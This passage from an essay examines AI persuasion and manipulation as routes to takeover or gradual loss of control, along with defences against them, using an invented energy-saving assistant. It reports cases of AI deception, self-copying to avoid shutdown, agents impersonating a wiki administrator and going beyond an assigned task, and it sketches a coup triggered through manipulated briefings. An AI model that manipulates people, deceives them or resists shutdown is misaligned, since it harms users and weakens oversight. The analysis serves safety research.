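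This route requires an institution that accepts documents from the system, or from someone it acts for, and responds without asking why they were sent. Agents can already produce such documents. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a man who says that Meta closed his accounts because it had detected his AI agent. He says the agent then set up emails to members of Congress and filed the whole lawsuit against Meta by itself. Filing a lawsuit is much easier than winning one, and this is one man's account of an agent that was taking his side.

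Institutions can also change their rules when somebody exploits those rules. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would sooner close the stock markets and require anyone who wanted shares to sign for them on paper, in person.

That reply is good when people notice the problem and can still do the work another way, but it gets weaker as institutions come to depend on the system. A court that has let its clerks go after using AI to draft and sort its papers for ten years can't return to doing that work by hand within a week.

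### Changing what people want and believe

For the last route, suppose the energy assistant runs for five winters. At first it frightens people, but later it finds that praise works as well, and it tells families how much less heating their neighbours use. Those neighbours have been getting the same messages. Gradually, a million households come to regard a warm house in the evening as wasteful and slightly embarrassing. Complaints stop, and when the company surveys its customers, they sincerely say they are satisfied.

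Heating that used six kilowatt-hours over four hours drew an average of 1.5 kilowatts, so a million homes have reduced evening demand by 1.5 gigawatts. The company closes a power station of about that size, and builders start fitting smaller heaters. If a new manager then removes the assistant, the families may not want to return to their old evening routines, and the grid could no longer supply them if they all did.

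The change in this example is hard to reverse because people now judge it by standards that it produced, much as with reward lock-in, and because they have dismantled what they would need to go back. To bring this about, the system has to push in the same direction for years without much opposition.

*Risks from AI persuasion* finds mixed evidence on existing methods of persuasion and no clear example of an easy way to influence people on a large scale. It suggests this is because people who changed their behaviour in important ways after a short talk with someone they didn't trust would have been at an evolutionary disadvantage. But friends and partners probably influence people much more. An AI system that people spend enough time with might therefore have a large effect, even if it is no more persuasive than a person.

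The strongest field evidence that such a change can persist comes from the experiment on X, where the algorithm's effects remained after it was switched off. But those effects were small, and persuasion in a single conversation mostly wears off.

How well people resist may also depend on the subject. A family in a cold house is reminded every evening that something is wrong, but someone who has gradually come to distrust a foreign leader has no such reminder and so has less reason to reconsider.

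### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

These routes can lead to two different disasters. In a sudden takeover, a system becomes too powerful to stop before people can organise a response. In Bostrom's version, it prepares in secret and then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over one decision after another, usually for sensible reasons, until they can no longer reclaim them.

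Only a sudden takeover needs a system that plans and has a hidden aim. Such a system must work out which people it needs, win them over and conceal what it is doing from anyone who might intervene. The second route, through key decisions, therefore matters most for a sudden takeover. In the five-winter example, the assistant never planned beyond that night's meter reading, so even a perfect test for secret plans would find nothing.

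A planned takeover can also build on existing reliance. An AI system would have much less left to do if a government already relied on it to write briefings and run payments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It places influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use, loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, and threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks, which arise from wide use of AI. The energy assistant belongs partly in each category. It manipulates people, but nobody is using it maliciously, and it does exactly what its score rewards. An organisation that assigned malicious use to one team and malfunctions to another could leave nobody responsible for the assistant.

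Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in manipulation experiments. In later experiments, in 2026, AI systems even beat champion debaters. The finding that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use bears more directly on loss of control, because tests may then fail to reveal dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5, by contrast, seems to have treated real people as part of a test. A model that behaves differently when it thinks nothing is real can therefore be dangerous either because it behaves well in tests or because it behaves badly in real use that it mistakes for a test.

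### Why Linch thinks persuasion is central to takeover

Linch argues that people who work on AI safety mostly treat persuasion as one risk among many, when it should be near the top of the list. The case, published in December 2026, has five steps:

1. Current AI systems are within the human range at persuasion.
2. They could go well beyond the best humans, and are reasonably likely to do so soon.
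3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover.
4. It could also be catastrophic without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs when people most need good judgement, or by fixing preferences that they would have rejected on reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch uses "superhuman" to mean meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects. For example, an AI that was a better politician than Bill Clinton and a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai would qualify, even without hypnosis or irresistible arguments. "Persuasion" here includes honest argument, lying, pressure and misleading selections of true facts, but not crude threats or crude payments, so a system that merely paid electricians would not count.

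An AI would probably use persuasion early in a takeover, when it may still need people's help. As Tadepalli describes the worry, an AI that can't yet act in the world by itself could convince people to act on its behalf.

Linch's definition also includes changing what people expect of one another, as when a general comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a country has ten generals, and each will join a coup only if at least six of the others do. Nobody joins if they all expect nobody to, and everyone joins if they all expect the rest to. A system that wrote all ten generals' briefings might cause a coup by changing these expectations, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. It would fail if the generals called each other and compared briefings.

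The second and third steps are predictions, and the weak results of AI persuasion outside experiments give them only modest support. Tadepalli argues more broadly that persuasion is one of the few skills without clear right answers for which people can compare test results with real-world results, and that the tests predicted those results poorly.

Linch has also become less confident about the order of events. In November 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans toward treating a pause in AI development as the higher priority. This weakens the third step in particular, because a system that can already improve AI by itself may need to persuade fewer people to help it.

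### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Many takeover scenarios assume that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals, and that a more intelligent machine might gain a similar advantage over humans. Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, without any such gain in power. Perhaps a supercomputer would be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, which has a far smaller brain but isn't ruled by elephants.

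One participant in the reading group attributed human power to language, writing and accumulated knowledge rather than to intelligence, noting that people 20,000 years ago could do very little compared with people today. Another objected that people of that period had already spread across the planet, as chimpanzees never did, so intelligence must have contributed.

If culture matters as much as the first participant believed, a clever machine in a sealed room would be less formidable than Bostrom feared. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and its owners have often connected it to email, payments and other people's computers. Davis argues strongly that intelligence doesn't automatically turn into power, but his argument barely applies to a system whose power comes from its connections. The energy assistant, for example, could cause a blackout with no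 more intelligence than it takes to write a good offer.

Davis's point also suggests a limit on what Linch's superhuman persuader could do. Even a better diplomat can't stop two generals from phoning each other. Unusual skill matters less the more easily people can find things out for themselves instead of relying on what the system tells them.

### Goals without desires

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project (IGP), thinks fears of human extinction from AI rest on fallacies. According to an IGP summary, one is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human-like goals, desires and a drive to survive. Another is the belief that superior calculating power would give a machine unlimited control over resources and institutions. Moody (2026) similarly objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" makes good headlines but obscures the real issues.

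Critics have reason to complain about how some AI tests are described. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want its owners to shut it down. Quanta Magazine looked at transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had supplied an email explaining how it could copy itself.

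Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that human intelligence doesn't work like this. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start by accumulating all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a system can't care about surviving unless it has something like a body that it must constantly maintain, whereas a language model's words make no difference to whether the model continues to exist.

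Manipulation doesn't depend on caring, though Di Paolo may be right about what caring requires. The simulated feed that polarised its users had no desires, only a reward for clicks. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to share notes on their tasks and imitated an administrator's username using a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. That behaviour isn't harmless, even if it isn't called "rogue".

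Mitchell's coffee example is a better objection, because it challenges the claim that an ordinary goal would lead an AI to seek power. The AISI incident partly answers it, since the agent had an ordinary task and went far beyond it, deceiving strangers in the process. But the agent was trying to finish a test, not to secure lasting power, which makes gradual harm and one-off accidents more plausible than a takeover. Mitchell herself told the magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

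Mueller's point about unlimited control is also strongest against takeover. It applies less to a blackout, which requires a system to control only one thing for one minute.

### What the literature on catastrophe leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They found that hardly any discussed the conditions their scenarios depended on, such as chips, data centres, investment, politics or the power of large technology companies. Most treated AI as a separate agent whose abilities simply kept growing. Some gave precise-looking probabilities, which in the reviewers' view make guesses seem authoritative. Others described a sudden leap in intelligence without making clear what signs to look for. The reviewers want researchers to pay more attention to how AI is embedded in society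 now.

Much of this criticism is fair. A plan in which "the AI persuades someone to help it" has to explain who pays, who has to approve and what happens when a person refuses. Whether each of the four routes works depends on those details. For example, the electricians come only if the assistant has a budget, and the malicious code gets in only if the maintainer approves it.

The review covers only part of the evidence, though. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, using terms such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI". The search left out company reports and preprints, and its terms would rarely have matched papers about how a feed changes its users. The matplotlib affair and the AISI incident happened after the search. This missing evidence concerns real connections between AI systems and people, although it is more informative about small harms than about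 extinction.

Attention to social conditions does not always make disaster look less likely. In one of the reviewed papers, Leggett argues that companies and markets have already formed a machine that is better than any human at manipulating individuals. On this view, a company and its software are parts of the same system, and the company keeps the software running for profit. The energy company could switch off its assistant, but its managers have little reason to do so while they see evening demand falling as they had hoped.

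## Preventing, detecting and correcting such influence

If the electricity company's managers banned the frightening messages, the assistant would still score better by changing what families believe, so training would favour whichever permitted message worked best on them. A more thorough fix would be to stop giving the assistant credit for changing beliefs at all.

### Scoring a system as if it had changed nobody

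*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) works out how to do this. It calls part of a system's surroundings *delicate* when it is both *subtle*, meaning that designers struggle to write a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that a system deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, as are a family's beliefs about its heater and bills.

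It isn't enough to leave beliefs out of the score, since the energy assistant's meter reading already does that. Farquhar and colleagues instead change which consequences of an action count:

1. The designers pick a default action, such as sending the polite reminder and leaving the appliances alone.
2. They estimate how the delicate state would have developed after the default action.
3. They score every possible action as if the delicate state had followed that default course, and count the action's other effects as usual.

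For an action *a* and a default *d*, the assistant's score becomes

expected saving after a, with beliefs as they would have been after d.

This is a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the effects that travel along certain paths in the causal diagram. In kilowatt-hours per home, and assuming that savings from messages and dishwashers simply add up, it gives these scores:

| Tonight's action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
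|---|---|---|
| Polite reminder, dishwasher left alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frightening message, dishwasher left alone | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Polite reminder, dishwasher delayed | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Frightening message, dishwasher delayed | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The frightening message would still make families turn off their heaters, but the assistant would get no extra credit for it. It would still get half a kilowatt-hour of credit for delaying the dishwasher, which is what the engineers wanted it to do.

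Scoring actions in this way is equivalent to ordinary scoring in a diagram without the arrows that lead from the action to beliefs, whether directly or through something else the action changes, such as the temperature of a bedroom. Without those arrows, no path runs from the decision through beliefs to the score, so the system provably has no instrumental control incentive over beliefs.

It can still respond to changes that it didn't cause. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. (Nothing in its score gives it a reason to pull anyone out.)

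### What the new score leaves open

In the table, the polite and frightening messages score the same. This removes the assistant's reason to frighten people without giving it a reason not to, so the company would still need a rule against lying. The assistant also loses credit for honest messages, because even a truthful note about cheap electricity works through what families believe. Similarly, a maths tutor would get no reward for teaching if its designers treated all of its pupils' beliefs as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

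A system can also change people without trying to. If the assistant turns the radiators down a little every evening, families may conclude that their heater is failing and become as worried as if the assistant had told them so. So the method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

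They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions and can think critically about them. The experiment on X supports this more for party loyalty than for opinions about current issues. This stability is hard to prove and could easily be lost. If the posts that most interest someone also happen to radicalise them, a feed optimised only for their interest will radicalise them too.

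Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. It didn't stop the drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even articles picked at random changed their interests somewhat.

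The last difficulty is calculating the score. Suppose the assistant turns the heater down tonight, and the house is cold tomorrow. The cold affects tomorrow's electricity use directly, because the heater has to work harder, and indirectly, by changing what the family believes about the heater. To score tonight's action, the engineers need to know how much power a cold house would use if the family believed what they would have believed in a warm one. No real family is ever in that position, so the engineers can't get this figure from experiments alone once effects last beyond a single step. They can get it from a good simulation, but someone has to build it, and beliefs are hard to observe.

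### Shorter horizons and changing places

A simpler idea is to limit how far ahead a system plans. Carroll and colleagues, in the work that introduced Bob, separate three effects of shortening this horizon. It prevents slow kinds of influence, since a system that looks five steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes ten. It leaves the system no incentive to use some other kinds, because the reward arrives too late to count. But it also makes the system ignore the later downsides of influence, as with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

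A shorter time horizon would not stop the energy assistant from sending its frightening message, because the message gets results the same evening. A longer horizon might even help, if frightened families eventually mute the assistant.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which also addresses delayed rewards. It trains many copies of a program in separate but similar environments and moves each copy to a different environment after every step. With the twenty assistants in twenty towns, an assistant that spent a week making one town anxious would have moved on before the anxiety lowered the readings. The next assistant there would get the benefit and rank higher, so training would no longer favour the assistant that had done the damage.

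In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was in small populations with very frequent rankings, where programs still cooperated with their future selves up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work in the simulated news site. Farquhar and colleagues repeated that test and found that swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the programs more accurate, which led them to show readers more of the same topics and ultimately changed those readers more.

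### Penalising unnatural change

Both methods target a system's incentives without considering how its users' preferences change. In their 2022 simulations of feeds, Carroll and colleagues tested a method that does consider those changes. Designers choose some preference changes that they trust, called *safe shifts*, and penalise the feed for moving users away from them. The simulations used two kinds of safe shift. In one, people keep their initial preferences. In the other, their preferences change as they would with a feed of random posts, which stands in for having no recommender system.

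To apply the penalty, they score the posts a user chose three times, by the preferences the user has now, by the original preferences and by those a random feed would have produced. Training then maximises the sum. These are the results for feeds that maximised long-term engagement:

| Preferences used to judge the chosen posts | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current ones | 7.49 | 5.28 |
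| Original ones | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, people ended up choosing posts that were worthless to them by their original standards. The penalty largely fixed this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was almost 30 percent, which a company that sells advertising might consider large.

These figures rely on perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change, which no company has. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer people's preferences from their past choices, and used it in place of that knowledge. The penalised feed did nearly as well as before, with a total of 15.5 instead of 16.1. The model overestimated the unpenalised feed's total, at 7.2 instead of the true 3.4, but it still ranked the two feeds correctly, so it would have been useful for choosing between them.

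The method assumes that designers know how people choose among posts. It is also deliberately cautious, penalising any change that nobody has listed as safe, including good ones. A random feed also isn't much like having no feed. In the Indian trial, people given a random feed spent much less time on the platform.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that all such methods ignore whether the person welcomes the change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe feed that gradually got him to enjoy them would help him, but a penalty on unnatural shifts would discourage this change, and a path-specific objective would provide no incentive for it.

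His wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about his own preferences. People also have preferences about how they change, and might welcome a change that comes from learning and experience but not the same change brought about by trickery. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could tell people how an item is likely to affect them and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. It could also show them what it has inferred about them, so someone who once watched a 1970s musical could say it was a one-off.

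This would help distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, even though their numbers are identical. Diana may well wish that she liked exercise, whereas ordinary Bob does not wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues mention that their model cannot directly represent such wishes.

Ashton and Franklin admit that asking people for consent has a weakness, because a system that needs their consent gains from changing what they consent to. Bob, if asked after his conversion, would probably say he was glad of it. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are harder to shift than ordinary ones, since a burger bar may make someone hungry without affecting their wish to be healthy, but they leave open how much harder.

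### Eight definitions of a well-behaved system

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should do for a person whose preferences can change. Each definition says whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| The person's at the end | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
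| The person's at the start | Early views lock in, and the system may still push a man into becoming an unhappy poet |
| The person's, as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop any better than that, and may still push the poet |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves that development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's at the next moment only | Clickbait pays, and the system is less capable |
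| That of one version of the person, which designers choose as the right one | Designers have to choose, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| Every possible version's, so that none would be better off if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The fifth and eighth definitions are cautious, but the other six can reward influence that people wouldn't want. Path-specific objectives and safe shifts both resemble the fourth definition. The eighth protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it also prevents Diana's trainer from nudging her off the couch, because she would object while tired.

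These small, invented cases prove that each definition can fail, but not that it fails in every case. Even under the strictest definition, the energy assistant could delay dishwashers, as long as no version of the family cares what time the dishes are done. Problems arise when a system is meant to change people, as with a therapist or a tutor, or can't avoid changing them, as with a feed.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

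If no objective is safe in every case, people have to monitor what the system does. Asking its users is an unreliable check, because the system may have changed how they answer. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a woman who wanted to eat healthily later ordered fast food. Her assistant had been rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than reminding her to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied, so a customer survey would record a success, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

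People whom an AI has manipulated may defend it. Bob, once converted, would complain if someone took away his conspiracy theories, and the families who learned over five winters to find a warm house embarrassing might sign a petition to keep the assistant. But people also defend healthy influences, as Diana will defend her trainer once she is fit. Praise from users who have changed is therefore poor evidence of whether they were manipulated, and an investigator needs to know how the change came about.

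One way to detect such influence is to withhold the messages from some people. If the electricity company had sent none to ten thousand randomly chosen homes, it could have compared bedroom temperatures there with those in other homes after a month and seen the harm without asking anyone's opinion. However, this comparison wouldn't have predicted the blackout.

Other tests answer narrower questions. A causal diagram shows whether an incentive could exist, and a unit test shows whether a training method tends to produce a model that acts on it. Google DeepMind's experiments (2026) measure a model's tactics and their effects, but only for goals that researchers supply, so they don't show which goals a model would learn from training on a company's own score.

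Continuous monitoring needs a definition of manipulation precise enough for software to apply. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason such measures have had mixed success. Training a model to be truthful can backfire by rewarding subtler deception. Training it to support people's well-being requires choosing between what they want now and what they would want after thinking about it. Williams and colleagues tried filters, but these missed a booking chatbot that had stopped lying and started discouraging users instead. Protecting users directly is no easier, since AI labels haven't worked and people who know a lot about AI are deceived as often as anyone else.

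### Warnings during a conversation

More specific warnings have worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering them toward risky investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on the screen marked each manipulative reply. Clicking a mark showed the suspicious phrase, the name of the tactic and the goal it might serve.

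People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. The unwarned group also trusted the chatbot's intentions more, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 3.5, which is more direct evidence that people can think well of a system that is working against them.

The warnings worked partly because, before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and the software passed this on to the participant. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. A system that has picked up a manipulative habit in training wouldn't disclose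 its tactics this way, and may not plan them at all.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more suspicious. The warnings changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than their intentions to follow its advice. In the conversations with warnings, about 40 percent of people's messages went along with the chatbot without resistance and fewer than 5 percent challenged its motives, though these figures include messages sent before the first warning. Smith and colleagues worry that such a warning tool could reassure people into staying in a conversation they ought to leave.

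### Who else might notice

Outsiders often find what a company's own tests miss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists user complaints, employee reports and notice from regulators or the press among the ways the company might learn of a safety incident. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and X says its feed no longer favours replies as it did. Customers can also leave, which gives a rival electricity company a reason to advertise an assistant that doesn't frighten older people.

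These are good reasons to doubt that crude manipulation of millions of people would last for years in a country with newspapers and competitors. If a million homes were left cold, newspapers would cover it widely. GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous enough for users to notice and dislike, which is partly why OpenAI corrected it so quickly.

Other kinds of influence are harder to detect. If a chatbot encourages only the 2 percent of users who are easiest to exploit, the other 98 percent have nothing to report, and the 2 percent may be grateful. Influence through feeds takes a long time to detect because an outsider sees only one person's feed at a time. The Stanford researchers collected their data on X in the autumn of 2024, and the public read about the results in 2026. Competition helps less when rivals have the same objective, since someone who leaves one feed that maximises clicks will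 probably join another.

Correcting the system also requires someone who has the power to change it and wants to. In the energy example, the complaints and the savings may go to people in different departments.

### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act, which has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, comes closest to covering influence that nobody intended. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

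The word "effect" means that a company can break this rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, and the Act's preamble adds that it need not have intended the harm. The frightening messages would probably qualify, since they are false and get people to turn off their heating, including in homes with babies and frail grandparents. The company's best defence would be that it did not use the technique "purposefully", because no person chose it. The true message about cheap electricity would almost certainly be legal, even though it caused a blackout. A feed that selects true but infuriating posts would be difficult to prosecute, because someone would have to show that it impaired people's judgement and that significant harm followed.

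The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess their most capable models for four risks. One is harmful manipulation, described as "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", particularly by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Although "enabling" and "strategic" suggest a person with a plan, the code also lists a model's own tendencies, including a tendency to deceive, among the things companies should consider, which leaves room for influence that no one planned. The code doesn't apply to a social media feed that runs on a specialised ranking model.

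Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for it, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level in its chapter on misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's abilities. A separate chapter covers misaligned models, but its thresholds concern stealth, awareness of the model's own situation and the ability to do AI research. A model that learned to frighten families because it was rewarded for their meter readings wouldn't clearly belong in either chapter.

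The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company removed this category in April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's explanation that persuasion doesn't meet the policy's definition of severe harm and needs solutions for whole systems or societies. Mowshowitz replies that this treats the danger as ordinary and reversible, and that the danger may not stay that way.

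OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework sets three tiers of risk for each of its other categories but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". For manipulation, it relies mainly on monitoring after release instead of tests beforehand. Monitoring is a sensible way to look for influence that develops in use, but the framework's examples are all deliberate campaigns, such as election interference. Another category, loss of control, includes a model acting by itself in a way that would be extortion if a person did it. That would cover an agent that threatened a landlord to get a boiler replaced, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a million slightly misleading messages.

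In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because it thought the ability was too poorly understood. That version therefore set no limit on manipulation, whether intended or not. Anthropic has since revised the policy and signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation regardless of its own policy.
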